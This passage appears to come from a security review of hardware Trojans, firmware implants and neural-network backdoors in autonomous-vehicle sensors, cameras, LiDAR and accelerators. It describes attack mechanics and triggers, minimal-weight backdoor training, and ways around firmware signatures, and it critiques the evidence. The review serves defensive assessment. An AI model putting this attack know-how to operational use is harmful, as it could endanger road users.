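The researchers disabled a light sensor by having the Trojan short-circuit its power supply. The current reached 0.99 amperes, part of the circuit heated to more than 170 °C, and the sensor did not recover when they switched the power off and on. The damage occurred in the Trojan's own switch, outside the path that the sensor's protection covers. A strict current limit on the main supply could prevent the burn-out, but the Trojan could still make the sensor useless by repeatedly tripping that limit.

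### Results from 14 sensors

The experiments covered 14 sensors, whose transducers work on six principles. One microphone model appears twice, once with each design, so there were 13 models. None of the sensors was a camera, radar or LiDAR.

For each sensor the researchers sent the trigger 50 times and counted how often it had the intended effect. They also compared the readings x̃ᵢ of the altered sensor, while the Trojan was inactive, with the readings xᵢ of an untampered one:

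similarity = 1 − (1/n) Σ |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| / |xᵢ|.

For microphones they compared the sound spectra instead.

| Sensors | Design | Success in 50 trials | Similarity | Test for false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 light | Added circuit | 82–100% | 99.4–99.9% | 72 hours |
| 2 temperature | Added circuit | 96–100% | 97.8–99.0% | Readings from 20 to 80 °C |
| 2 microphones | Added circuit | 96–98% | 99.7–99.9% | 10 hours of recorded sound |
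| 2 infrared | Added circuit | 94–96% | 100% | 4 hours at an office door |
| 1 pressure | Added circuit | 96% | 99.3% | Duration not stated |
| 1 microphone | Chosen components | 100% | 99.8% | 10 hours in a laboratory and an office |
| 2 inclination | Chosen components | 98–100% | 99.2–99.4% | 45 readings of 10 seconds per sensor |
| 1 temperature | Chosen components | 96% | 99.1% | 50 readings |

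The 82 per cent success rate came from a light sensor whose packaging weakened the trigger laser. Even with 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could be about 94 per cent. For the inclination sensors, an attempt counted as a success if it came within 20 per cent of a preliminary trial's result, so success did not require precise control.

No sensor triggered by accident, which is encouraging for an attacker, but the tests were short. Seventy-two hours without a false trigger cannot rule out an average of about one a day, and 45 ten-second readings total only seven and a half minutes. A car sensor has to work for years amid vibration, heat and electrical interference. If a Trojan activated by accident even once a month, a large fleet would probably reveal it.

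The altered sensors had almost normal drift, noise and response time. Their power consumption differed by more than 10 per cent in four of the 14 cases. Wang and colleagues consider this inconspicuous because power consumption also varies in ordinary use. Sound, for example, can more than double the consumption of a microphone. But a tester who compared two sensors under identical conditions might well notice the difference.

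### What a Trojan adds to signal injection

Signal injection depends on accidental weaknesses, which can differ between models and between versions of the same model. An attacker who implants a weakness chooses in advance which signal will work. The experiments compared the two approaches directly.

| Sensor and aim | Untampered sensor | Sensor with a Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone: silence it | Works up to 0.5 m | Works up to 5.1 m |
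| Microphone: insert a spoken command | Noise only | Speech-recognition software understands the command |
| Temperature: shift the reading | −2.2 to +5.6 °C | −11.6 to +27.1 °C |
| Inclination: shift the reading | Reading stays correct | Error of up to 159° |
| Light: control the reading | Laser mainly raises it | Fixed at a preset value, including a low one |
| Infrared or pressure: control the reading | Reading stays correct | Fixed at a preset value |

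The microphone result is the most informative, because the researchers used the same ultrasound at the same power with and without the Trojan, and the Trojan increased the range tenfold. The attack did not work at all on a second microphone model until they added the Trojan. The last row shows less than it seems to, because an ordinary pressure sensor has no microphone to pick up ultrasound and the attacker had added one.

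Most of the tests were done at close range. The 50 trials used a distance of one metre for light sensors and 20 centimetres for microphones, and a separate test on an infrared alarm also used one metre. Even at 5.1 metres, a Trojan with a timing circuit would be hard to trigger from the roadside, because the trigger has to last several seconds and a car at 50 km/h crosses a circle of that radius in less than three-quarters of a second. The attacker would need to target the car at a traffic light or in a car park, or keep a transmitter close to it. A latch makes this more practical because the false reading can continue after the car drives off. The versions with an extra transducer have no timing circuit, so a brief signal might be enough to trigger them.

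Wang and colleagues modified only one unit for each case, and most of the Trojans were prototype circuits on separate boards. But they built one into a microphone's circuit board, where it occupied about 6 by 2 millimetres, so size is probably not a serious obstacle. Variation between parts could be a serious obstacle, since the same method produced an error of 159 degrees in one inclination sensor but only 26 degrees in a closely related model. An attacker who relied on chosen components would have to test them on the exact sensor targeted, and might still get uneven results across a production run.

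### A simulated car and a simulated aircraft

To show what a false reading could do, the researchers connected a pressure sensor containing a Trojan to a simulated car. The sensor measured how hard the driver pressed the brake pedal. A small circuit board read the sensor and sent the value to a vehicle controller on a computer. With the Trojan inactive, the simulated car stopped in time for an obstacle. With the Trojan active, the reading went to zero, the controller did not brake, and the car hit the obstacle.

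They also fed readings from an inclination sensor into a flight simulator and introduced a 30-degree error. The flight controller tried to correct a tilt that did not exist, and the aircraft rolled to the right and lost height.

Both outcomes follow almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers describe no second sensor against which the false reading could have been checked. A car with two pedal sensors, or with a hydraulic connection between the pedal and the brakes, might still have stopped. The test also provides little evidence about whether a Trojan could deceive a perception system, because a pedal sensor measures the movement of the driver's foot and not the road.

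The only demonstration on a real vehicle involved its voice assistant. A Trojan recovered spoken commands from ultrasound, the researchers fed them into the car's microphone, and a door opened. The researchers had not installed the Trojan in the car.

### Cameras: the lens and the data link

Little has been published on hardware Trojans in cameras. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 security papers. None targeted the digital processing that many image sensors perform on the chip, such as correcting faulty pixels and adjusting contrast. None dealt with the colour filters that cover the pixels, and only five dealt with the image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw values into a colour picture. Most of the others involved light, sound or printed patterns aimed at untampered cameras.

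The analogue methods tested on other sensors are hard to apply to cameras. A camera's image sensor usually converts light into numbers within a single chip, so a board assembler cannot simply swap an amplifier or filter. An attacker would have to tamper with the chip during design or manufacture, or replace it entirely. The published demonstrations alter other parts of the camera.

The dissertation *Reimagining the Machine Vision Pipeline in Cyber Physical Systems* tested a supply-chain attack in which a modified camera lens hides an object, so the image is falsified before the light reaches any electronics.

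An attacker can also tamper with the data link between the image sensor and the computer. In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) attached a device to this link in a small hobbyist camera. When active, the device overwrote some of the passing data and left a mark in the top left corner of the picture. The researchers had also trained a traffic-sign network with a neural backdoor, so that it would read any sign in a marked picture as a 120 km/h speed limit. About 5 per cent of the training pictures were marked.

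The network classified 83 per cent of 430 pictures correctly with the device inactive, and gave the attacker's label to 91 per cent of 420 pictures when it was active. (The paper's abstract has these two percentages the wrong way round.) When the researchers printed the mark on the pictures and photographed them, the attack's success rate fell to 11 per cent, because the mark no longer appeared in exactly the right place. This comparison favours the device, since they had trained the network with the mark in one fixed corner. A backdoor trained on marks in many positions should work better with a sticker.

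Oyama and colleagues suggest that someone could attach such a device to a shared car and activate it later by radio, or set it to activate when the car approaches a particular sign. Their laboratory version needed a programmable circuit board and an oscilloscope to time the interference. A production version could be far smaller, because a circuit of about 7 by 4 millimetres is enough to insert false pixels between an image sensor and its processor.

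Kühr and colleagues gave an earlier attack on the camera link their lowest risk rating because it required several experts and custom equipment within 10 centimetres of the target. That rating makes sense for an outsider who has to reach a finished car. A camera supplier or a workshop already has physical access to the part, so an assessor should rate the attack separately for them.

Oyama and colleagues recommend that the image sensor add a message authentication code to each picture. The receiving computer uses this short cryptographic tag to check that the picture has not changed since the sensor produced it. The tag would expose tampering on the link between the sensor and the computer, but not a modified lens or an analogue Trojan, because in those cases the sensor would add a valid tag to a false picture.

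### Camera processors that erase objects

Some cameras now use a neural network to reduce noise or remove the effects of rain and haze. The network outputs a whole picture, so a backdoor in it can change the picture that every later program receives. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that erases a person wearing a patterned cloak and fills the gap with plausible background.

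The researchers pasted images of the cloak into photographs of other places, added noise, and trained the network to recover the original photographs. The input didn't show what was behind the cloak, so the network tended to fill the gap with a blur. To correct this, they trained a second network to classify small patches of the picture as real or fake, and trained the first to produce patches that the second would classify as real.

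In 960 video frames of a person walking in the cloak, an object detector found the person in 95 per cent of the originals and in none of the processed frames. The 89 volunteers spotted the person in 26.8 per cent of the processed pictures, compared with 91.5 per cent when the cloak was left visible. On pictures without a cloak, the altered networks scored about 2 per cent lower on a standard measure of image quality, a drop that a buyer would be unlikely to notice.

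A second version erases stop signs that carry a small coloured square. The researchers printed 20 pictures of stop signs and stuck a printed square on or beside each one. The network erased 17 signs completely and three partly when the square was in the centre, and 14 completely and six partly when it was in a corner. When the square was next to the sign, the network erased nine completely and three partly, and left eight untouched.

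Zhu and colleagues changed only the network's weights, so this attack is a neural backdoor rather than a hardware Trojan. It matters for a hardware assessment because the car maker may buy the camera as a finished part with the network already inside. The car maker could then inspect its own sign-recognition network thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The researchers also assume that the camera discards the raw data, so an investigator would have only the falsified picture.

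Someone with access to the camera's neural network can check for a backdoor by searching for a pattern that the network replaces with background. This search exposed all the tested backdoors in one type of network, but missed the stop-sign version in another. Someone who sees only the pictures has less evidence. One automatic detector of manipulated images did no better than chance, and another caught some cases. However, the network sometimes left the shadow or reflection of a person it had erased.

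The results come from photographs and short videos with artificial noise, not from a moving car. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the picture, and its angle changes. The backdoor would have to erase the sign from nearly every frame, because a few clear frames might be enough for the car to recognise it and stop.

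## Tampering inside a LiDAR and its effect on a real vehicle

Malicious code in a LiDAR's own processor can add or delete points in the data the sensor is about to send. This is easier than erasing a stop sign with a backdoored camera network, which first has to find the sign in each frame. Hallyburton and Pajic wrote such LiDAR code and activated it with a light signal from as far as 300 feet (about 90 metres) away. In a separate test, they used it to make a real autonomous vehicle drive into a traffic barrel.

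### A light signal read by the sensor's own software

The sensor was an Ouster OS1-128, a rotating LiDAR. The malicious code ran in its firmware, between the step that turns echoes into distances and the step that sends out the point cloud. The vehicle's computer therefore received data in the normal format and at the normal time.

Such code needs a trigger, and Hallyburton and Pajic considered several. A timer would go off wherever the car was, possibly during the car maker's tests. Code that waited for a particular scene would have to analyse the surroundings continuously, which takes processing power and might attract attention. A network message would require access to a network that the car maker protects. They chose light, which a LiDAR has to let in anyway.

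The trigger exploits a LiDAR feature that keeps the two strongest echoes of each pulse. An attacker can send pulses of light into the scene, which the sensor can record as echoes, and a sequence of these false echoes can carry a message. The sensor needs no extra parts, because its ordinary firmware already detects and measures the echoes. The malicious code only has to compare the results with a few stored messages, each of which selects a different effect.

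The attacker must know the messages and the LiDAR's approximate wavelength, but does not need to know the vehicle's position or route. Sending a message takes about 0.4 seconds because it extends over several turns of the sensor, which faces the attacker only once per turn, about ten times a second.

### How spoofing from outside differs

In ordinary LiDAR spoofing, the attacker deceives the sensor using only laser light. To create a false object, they must know where the LiDAR is scanning at each instant and fire each pulse when it is set to receive an echo from that direction. Many newer LiDARs defeat this method by varying their timing at random. To hide a real object, the attacker can instead flood the receiver with rapid pulses. Flooding needs no synchronisation, but the beam has to stay on the sensor for as long as the object should remain hidden.

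Keeping a beam on a moving sensor is hard, since a beam aimed one degree off misses by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that does this. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by the laser light it emits, a motor keeps the device pointed at the LiDAR, and two beams, each about 60 centimetres wide, allow for small aiming errors. The parts cost about $2,300, and the researchers also used about $11,400 of general equipment, much of which an attacker could replace more cheaply.

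The researchers tested the device on a car approaching a pedestrian at speeds up to 60 km/h. For safety, the pedestrian stood beside the lane. While the car was between 70 and 20 metres away, flooding hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs roughly 20 metres to brake, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time.

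A modified attack, aimed at a LiDAR that checks whether incoming pulses are its own, worked well at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres at 60 km/h, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. The experiment therefore shows no clear effect at the distance that matters most for braking.

| | Laser spoofing (Sato and colleagues) | Code inside the sensor (Hallyburton and Pajic) |
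|---|---|---|
| Access beforehand | None | Someone must load the code |
| Aim | Automatic tracking of the LiDAR | Rough, or by reflection |
| Transmission | As long as the effect should last | About 0.4 seconds |
| Longest distance tested | 110 m | About 90 m |
| Fastest target tested | 60 km/h | About 56 km/h |
| Success rate | 96–100% at hiding a pedestrian, down to 20 m | Not reported |

The implant and outside spoofing differ little in distance and speed. The implant's advantages are that nobody has to track the car and the code fully controls the points. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that outside spoofers can falsify only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and they consider false objects closer than five metres difficult to produce in modern sensors. In one of the implant recordings, the false person appeared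 two metres from the LiDAR.

An outsider can also use electromagnetic interference, which needs little aiming but has to be done from close by. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports an attack from within four metres that hid a car more than 80 per cent of the time from a LiDAR on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h.

LiDAR makers can make outside spoofing even harder, but this would not affect the implant's payload. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip for a LiDAR that sends pulses in pairs, randomly varies their spacing and relative strength, and rejects echoes that do not match. In an indoor proof of concept, which applied the check to recorded data afterwards, 73 per cent of the measurements survived a flooding attack that otherwise ruined all of them. The check would accept genuine echoes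 from a barrel, but malicious code later in the processing could then delete them. The check might still block the light signal that activates the code if the chip discarded foreign pulses early enough, but neither group tested that.

### One implant, many vehicles

An outside spoofer has to set up and aim for every attack, whereas someone who plants code in a sensor pays most of the cost once. Let I be the cost of planting the code, t the cost of sending one trigger and s the cost of one spoofing attack. For n attacks, the implant costs I + nt and spoofing costs ns. If a trigger is cheaper to send than a spoofing attack, the implant becomes the cheaper method when

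n > I / (s − t).

The equipment is reusable in both cases, so s and t consist mainly of labour and the risk of getting caught. For an attack on one car, I dominates and spoofing is probably cheaper. The balance changes if the attacker gets the code into a firmware image that the manufacturer installs across a whole production run, because every car with that sensor is then a possible target. Hallyburton and Pajic add that one powerful emitter could in principle activate many sensors at once, since any compromised sensor that receives the message can decode it, but they did not test this.

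Uniformity also helps the defender, because an investigator who finds the code in one sensor knows where to look in all the others, and accidental activations are more likely to expose it. During outdoor drives, the code sometimes activated in ambient light without any signal from the attacker. The researchers attribute this to sunlight and the shortness of the message, but do not report how often it happened. A longer message would arise by chance less often but take longer to send. If the code activated by accident once in 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce ten unexplained events daily. An attacker would have to solve this problem before using the code in a fleet, though it matters much less for a single targeted car.

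### Tests of the trigger and the false people

With the sensor stationary indoors, the signal worked at about 46 metres, both directly and after reflection from a wall or ceiling. It also worked from other floors through a stairwell. Outdoors, the researchers activated the code from about 60 and 90 metres. They also mounted the sensor on a car's roof and drove past an attacker at the roadside at speeds up to about 35 mph (56 km/h). At that speed the car covers only about six metres during the 0.4-second signal, so a roadside attack is more practical with this Trojan than with the sensor Trojans whose timing circuits need a signal of several seconds. An attempt to send the signal through the window of a commercial building failed.

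These conditions are a selection from a larger set of trials, all of which, Hallyburton and Pajic write, "ultimately activated the malware". Some trials may have taken several attempts, and they give no success rate per attempt. An assessor therefore cannot use the published results to estimate the likelihood of an attack that needs the LiDAR to fail at one junction at one moment. The missing rate may not matter to an attacker who can wait beside a road and try again.

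An added object does harm only if the vehicle's software takes it for a real one. To test this, the researchers took FCAF3D, a public neural network that detects objects in indoor 3D data, and trained it further on their own LiDAR recordings of people. They then ran it on two recordings of the attack. In the shorter one, it detected the false person in every frame in which the figure was walking. In the longer one, it detected the false person in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77 per cent.

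The detector's average confidence score for the false people was 0.35 in one recording and 0.37 in the other, compared with a median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings. The false figures were evidently good enough imitations for this network. But the low score for real people suggests that the network performed poorly in these surroundings, and one cannot say whether 77 per cent is high or low without knowing how often it detected the real people.

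Simple checks on the points would not have helped much. A LiDAR's beams spread out with distance, so the gaps between points on an object should grow in proportion to its range. The ratio of gap to range was nearly the same for the false person (1.3 centimetres at 2.0 metres, or 0.65 centimetres per metre) as for the real people (2.3 centimetres at 3.7 metres, or 0.62 centimetres per metre). The malicious code generates the points, so its designer can adjust them to pass a given filter.

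### An emergency stop, an abandoned mission and a collision

Hallyburton and Pajic did their final tests on what they call a tactical autonomous vehicle, which was already in service and ran its usual software. The vehicle follows a route of GPS points and uses a LiDAR and cameras to stop for obstacles or steer around them. The researchers tampered only with the LiDAR, and the attacker sent the signal from about 30 metres away.

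In one test, the code put the LiDAR into an error state. The sensor stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop although nothing was in its way. The health report showed only that the data had stopped, so an operator would have to examine the LiDAR forensically to distinguish the attack from an ordinary fault.

In another, the code placed false people across the vehicle's path, with the empty "shadows" that real objects leave behind in a point cloud. The vehicle tried to steer around the false people, but the code kept adding more, and the vehicle eventually abandoned its mission.

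In the third test, as the vehicle approached a traffic barrel, the code removed the points in front of the vehicle, so the road ahead looked open. The vehicle kept going and hit the barrel, even though its cameras were working normally.

The emergency stop and the abandoned mission were fail-safe outcomes, which left the vehicle undamaged, while the collision was fail-dangerous. The vehicle's designers had planned for a LiDAR that stops sending data, but that precaution could not help when the LiDAR kept sending plausible data with the obstacle missing.

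The researchers demonstrated each effect once. They did not examine how the vehicle's software combined data from the LiDAR and the cameras, but inferred from the vehicle's behaviour that it relied mainly on the LiDAR for nearby obstacles. Another vehicle might give the cameras more weight and stop. The researchers state that the test vehicle would normally have avoided the barrel, but they do not describe a comparison run with the code inactive. A confidentiality agreement prevents them from releasing the video.

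An attack from outside the LiDAR, on different software, supports the result. Sato and colleagues used flooding to hide an inflatable car from a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of the inflatable car without the attack, but drove into it at no more than 5 km/h during the attack. Removing an obstacle from the point cloud therefore caused a collision in two different systems, at least when the LiDAR played a large part in detecting obstacles.

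Hallyburton and Pajic argue that anomaly detectors and comparisons between sensors would offer limited protection, because the false data look normal and a disagreement does not reveal which sensor is wrong. They did not test any such defence. The collision shows that one vehicle's ordinary sensor fusion failed, which is weaker evidence than a failed test of a system designed to detect a sensor sending false data.

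### Why firmware belongs in a hardware assessment

The researchers altered no circuits, so their implant is firmware malware rather than a hardware Trojan. An assessor should still examine it alongside the hardware. Car makers rarely inspect a LiDAR's firmware, and the companies that could alter its circuits, such as a component supplier or contract manufacturer, can often alter the firmware too. Dormant code passes the same acceptance tests as a dormant circuit and, once active, falsifies the data before any protection in the rest of the car applies. If one team assesses hardware and another assesses software, both can easily overlook the sensor firmware.

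The similarity to a hardware Trojan is limited. An attacker can change firmware without access to a chip factory, even years after the car was sold. An investigator who can read out the firmware can compare it with the manufacturer's copy, and can remove malicious code with an update instead of replacing the part, unless the code can interfere with the update. But in these experiments, even a perfect inspection of the LiDAR's chips would not have revealed the tampering.

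The experiments also do not show how hard it is to get such code into a sensor. Ouster's engineers helped the researchers modify the firmware in a closed test environment, and the researchers stress that they found no weakness in the company's products or supply chain. This is a fairly realistic starting point for a dishonest supplier, who would have the same knowledge and access. Someone tampering with a sensor in a workshop would have to work out the firmware without that help and get past any protections on it.

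### What a firmware signature leaves open

Manufacturers usually protect firmware with a digital signature. They use a secret key to compute the signature from the firmware file, and the sensor checks it with a matching public key before installing an update. With secure boot, the sensor also checks the firmware each time it starts. If anyone changes the file after it is signed, the check fails. Hallyburton and Pajic describe several ways malicious code can get into a sensor despite this protection.

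Some sensors may not verify their firmware at all. Car makers typically protect the main computer with secure boot, but each sensor needs its own. The industrial sensor maker SICK (2024) disclosed that two of its camera families, the InspectorP61x and P62x, installed firmware updates without validating them, so an attacker could load a modified version. A separate flaw in the update process of these cameras and SICK's TiM3xx laser scanners let someone with network access and a service login run commands with full control of the device. SICK fixed both flaws in new camera firmware and advised owners of older TiM3xx devices to update them only in a trusted environment. These are industrial sensors with accidental flaws, but they show that the problem exists in products on the market.

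Security practices vary among LiDAR makers. Hesai states that its LiDARs use digital signing, secure startup and secure upgrades. Ouster's *Introducing the REV8 OS Family* (2026) describes the company's newest sensors as "cybersecure to ISO 21434", a standard for managing cybersecurity in vehicle development. A buyer cannot tell from compliance with a standard which data the signature covers or who reviewed the code. Hallyburton and Pajic also note that vehicle security standards rely heavily on suppliers certifying themselves.

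A signature is also useless against malicious code inserted before the manufacturer signs the file. If a firm that writes part of the firmware hides such code in it, the manufacturer signs the result and every sensor accepts it as genuine. A thief with the secret key can also sign malicious firmware that the sensors will accept. Attestation does not help either, because the sensor would correctly report that it was running the approved firmware. The assessor has to ask who wrote each part of the code, whether anyone independent reviewed it before signing, and who can use the key.

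The signature typically does not cover the calibration data, which also affect the point cloud. If someone shifts the stored angle of the laser beams by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side. Changing the calibration data alone probably cannot produce a dormant attack like the one on the barrel, because the unmodified firmware contains no code that checks for a trigger. A constant error is easier to detect than a dormant attack, for example by driving the car past objects at known positions after every repair.

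## Accelerators altered without knowledge of the model

A Trojan built into an accelerator before the car maker has trained its network cannot contain instructions for changing that network. Once the chip is in use, the Trojan has to pick out a few numbers from a stream that could belong to a network for traffic signs or one for spoken commands, and it must do so without noticeably slowing the chip.

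Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem by leaving the Trojan's instructions blank until the car is on the road. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in 2024.

### Four stages, from the chip design to the stop sign

The target was the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD. It ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading a configuration file.

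In the first stage, the attacker adds a small memory and a switch to the part of the accelerator that loads weights. The memory holds no false weights yet, so the chip calculates what its designers intended. The attacker also has to leave a way to write to the memory later.

The second stage begins once the attacker can obtain a car. The attacker copies its sign-recognition network and trains a neural backdoor into the copy, so that it classifies a stop sign with a certain marker as "right of way". Comparing the two versions gives a short list of weights that differ. In the third stage, the attacker converts these weights to the accelerator's number format and writes them into the Trojan's memory.

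In the fourth stage, the car's software runs the original network as usual. When a portion of data containing a listed weight arrives, the switch passes on the false weight instead. In the version the researchers built, the Trojan identifies these portions by the memory address they come from.

The false weights exist only inside the accelerator, which returns its results to the software but not the weights, so checks of the network file find nothing wrong.

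Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which the software streams the weights, so that the Trojan cannot find the ones to replace. This would stop the attack but would not detect the Trojan. The order would have to stay secret or change often, since an attacker who can copy the network could probably copy a fixed order too.

### Making the backdoor small enough

The Trojan has to store every weight it replaces, so the attacker wants a backdoor that changes as few as possible. Let θ be the original weights, δ the changes to them, T the marker and F a set of stop-sign pictures. The ideal backdoor solves

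minimise ‖δ‖₀, subject to f(x; θ + δ) = y_s and f(x + T; θ + δ) = y_t for every x in F.

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the number of weights that change, y_s is the label "stop" and y_t is "right of way". The two conditions require the network to classify an ordinary stop sign correctly and a marked one incorrectly.

Trying every combination of weights would take far too long, so the researchers turned the conditions into penalties and trained the network to minimise

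Σ [ℓ(f(x; θ + δ), y_s) + ℓ(f(x + T; θ + δ), y_t)] + λ‖δ‖ₚ,

where the sum runs over the pictures in F. The loss ℓ grows as the network's answer moves away from the intended label. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets how heavily. A high λ gives a smaller backdoor that works less often.

To keep the list of changes short, the researchers also allowed changes only in the network's final layer and designed the marker to strongly excite a single neuron, the one its pixels influence most. After training, they ranked the changes by size and kept only as many of the largest as the backdoor needed. They used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city, and no training data from the victim.

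The choice of penalty mattered because of how accelerators store numbers. This table shows how many weights had to change to reach an attack success rate of 90 per cent, before and after conversion to 8-bit integers. The first row is an earlier method by Liu and colleagues.

| What the training penalises | Marker covers 2.25% of the picture: before / after | Marker covers 6.25%: before / after |
|---|---|---|
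| Nothing (earlier method) | 1,092 / 1,092 | 60 / 60 |
| Number of changes (p = 0) | 13 / 43,739 | 2 / 43,739 |
| Total size of changes (p = 1) | 80 / 80 | 7 / 7 |
| Squared size of changes (p = 2) | 202 / 202 | 12 / 12 |

Penalising the number of changes gives the shortest list, but the changes that remain are large. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels, which must cover everything from the smallest weight to the largest. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the levels are about 0.0008 apart. If the backdoor then raises one weight to 1.0, the levels have to cover a range of 1.1 and the gap grows to about 0.0043. Almost every other weight then rounds to a different integer, and the Trojan would have to store nearly the whole layer. The researchers therefore penalised the total size of the changes, which avoids this problem.

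A smaller marker requires a longer list of weight changes. With a marker covering 1 per cent of the picture, the same method had to change 617 weights. The number also depends on the network. With the 2.25 per cent marker, three other traffic-sign networks needed between 499 and 654 changes. A face-recognition network with more than ten million weights in its final layer needed only five, with a marker covering 7 per cent of the picture.

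Storage has since become less of an obstacle. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, changed a single bit in networks that store reduced-precision weights and reached an average attack success rate of 98.9 per cent, with no average loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They did not study altered chips, but a Trojan that had to replace only one weight would need very little memory.

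### Results on the altered accelerator

The researchers ran VGG-16, an image classifier trained on German traffic signs, on the altered DPU. Conversion to 8-bit integers had already lowered its clean accuracy from 97.43 to 94.49 per cent. The backdoored versions stayed at around 94 per cent, so a buyer who noticed the drop would reasonably blame the conversion.

The conversion also weakened the backdoor, so the seven changes in the table were no longer enough. The attack success rate was 78.15 per cent with 30 replaced weights and levelled off at 83 per cent after about 40. The 30-weight version needed only 0.24 per cent more circuitry and added no clock cycles.

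Those 30 weights are 0.069 per cent of the total that the researchers report. That share matches the roughly 44,000 weights in the final layer, not the more than 14 million in the whole network, so the backdoor is an even smaller share of the network.

The marker is easier to notice. It covered 6.25 per cent of the picture, a quarter of the width by a quarter of the height. On a stop sign 80 centimetres wide that filled the picture, it would be a 20-centimetre square. Passers-by would find it hard to miss, though they might take it for a sticker.

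More than one in five marked stop signs were not classified as "right of way", although Warnecke and colleagues call the attack reliable. The effect on a car depends on its software. A system that takes the most frequent label over many frames would probably accept the false one, while one that brakes after a few clear readings of "stop" might still stop. The markers were also added to the test pictures digitally. In the camera experiment by Oyama and colleagues, a printed mark worked far less often than one inserted electronically, so the success rate on a real road could be considerably lower.

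The demonstration also omitted the hidden input that an attacker would need to load false weights into a chip with fixed circuits. The researchers used an FPGA, where they could load the weights by replacing the configuration file, so the figure of 0.24 per cent does not include this input. They argue that the Trojan would also work on fixed chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture. That is plausible for the circuit that swaps the weights, but the experiment did not show how well the hidden input would escape notice.

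### Reaching the car a second time

According to Warnecke and colleagues, an attacker needs access at least twice, once before the accelerator leaves the factory and once afterwards. In the second stage, the attacker can copy the network from a single car if the others run the same software version, but needs access to every target to load the false weights.

The first of these jobs looks feasible. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a conference talk, describes how researchers gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by voltage glitching, which means briefly disturbing a chip's power supply to cause an error at a critical moment. According to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, they could then extract "arbitrary code and user data". Someone with that much control could probably also copy the networks. The attack required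 physical work on the computer, but an attacker could buy a car and do that work without time pressure.

An attacker who can already control the computer in the target car could alter the weights or the software directly. A Trojan in the chip is therefore worth the trouble mainly if the car checks its software, or if the attacker expects an investigation after the crash. Reinstalling the network file would not remove the Trojan's false weights.

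Even this advantage has limits. On a fixed chip, the false weights must survive when the driver switches off the car, so the chip needs permanent storage for them or the attacker needs a program that reloads them at every start. An investigator could find that program. A new version of the network can also defeat the attack. When Warnecke and colleagues trained three networks further and applied the old replacements, the attack still succeeded in 79 to 92 per cent of cases on average. But their Trojan would first have to recognise the updated network, and if the update moved the weights to other addresses, the Trojan could not do so until someone reprogrammed it.

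Using an FPGA in the car largely removes the attacker's need for two accesses. Anyone who can replace the FPGA's configuration file can add the circuit and the false weights together, long after manufacture. Encryption and signatures can protect the file, but Warnecke and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers broke such protection. An assessor should treat the configuration file as carefully as firmware, even though it defines circuits rather than software.

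### A Trojan that leaks the weights

An attacker who cannot copy the network from the car's storage may be able to measure it while it runs. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, presented by Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues in 2023, describes a Trojan designed to do this. In the paper, the attacker knows the network's structure, which is often public, but not its weights.

The target is an analogue accelerator, which stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, that is, how easily current flows through it. If the inputs are voltages Vᵢ and the weights are conductances Gᵢ, the current at the end of a column of cells is

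I = Σ VᵢGᵢ,

so the chip multiplies and adds without any digital arithmetic. A converter then turns the current into pulses. Larger currents produce faster pulses, which leave a pattern in the chip's power consumption.

In normal operation, many weights contribute to the current and many converters run at once, so a single weight is hard to read from the power consumption pattern. The attacker uses a special picture to activate the Trojan, which diverts current away from all converters except one. A second picture with a single dark pixel then isolates one weight. The attacker measures the power consumption, looks up the pattern in a prepared library, and repeats the process for the other weights.

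In simulations, the method recovered more than 90 per cent of the weights in most designs. It recovered only 64.1 per cent from one type of memory with a coarse converter, but two more bits of precision raised this to 97.1 per cent. With 5-bit converters, a network rebuilt from the stolen weights came within 2.65 per cent of the original's accuracy for all four types of memory.

An approximate copy of the model may be good enough for planning a backdoor. The replacements that Warnecke and colleagues computed survived moderate changes to the network, and the errors in a stolen copy might do no more harm than such changes. Neither group tested a backdoor planned from a stolen copy.

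The test conditions were still far from those in a car. The simulated network recognised handwritten digits and had 41,000 weights, hundreds of times fewer than VGG-16. Wu and colleagues simulated the hardware because they found no openly available commercial chip of this kind. The attack also requires someone to feed chosen pictures to the chip while measuring its power supply with a fast oscilloscope.

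An attacker may not need a Trojan to learn the weights of a network on the digital accelerators that cars use today. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on untampered accelerators that observes when and where the chip accesses its memory. The attack uses this pattern to recover first the structure of the network and then weights, even though the data in memory are encrypted.

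### A memory controller that reacts to a picture

*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier Trojan that does not need the network's weights. The paper assumes that the attacker supplies only the memory controller, the circuit that passes data between the accelerator and the main memory. Chip designers often buy this block as an IP core, and its vendor needs no access to the network, the rest of the accelerator or the software that prepares the network to run on the accelerator.

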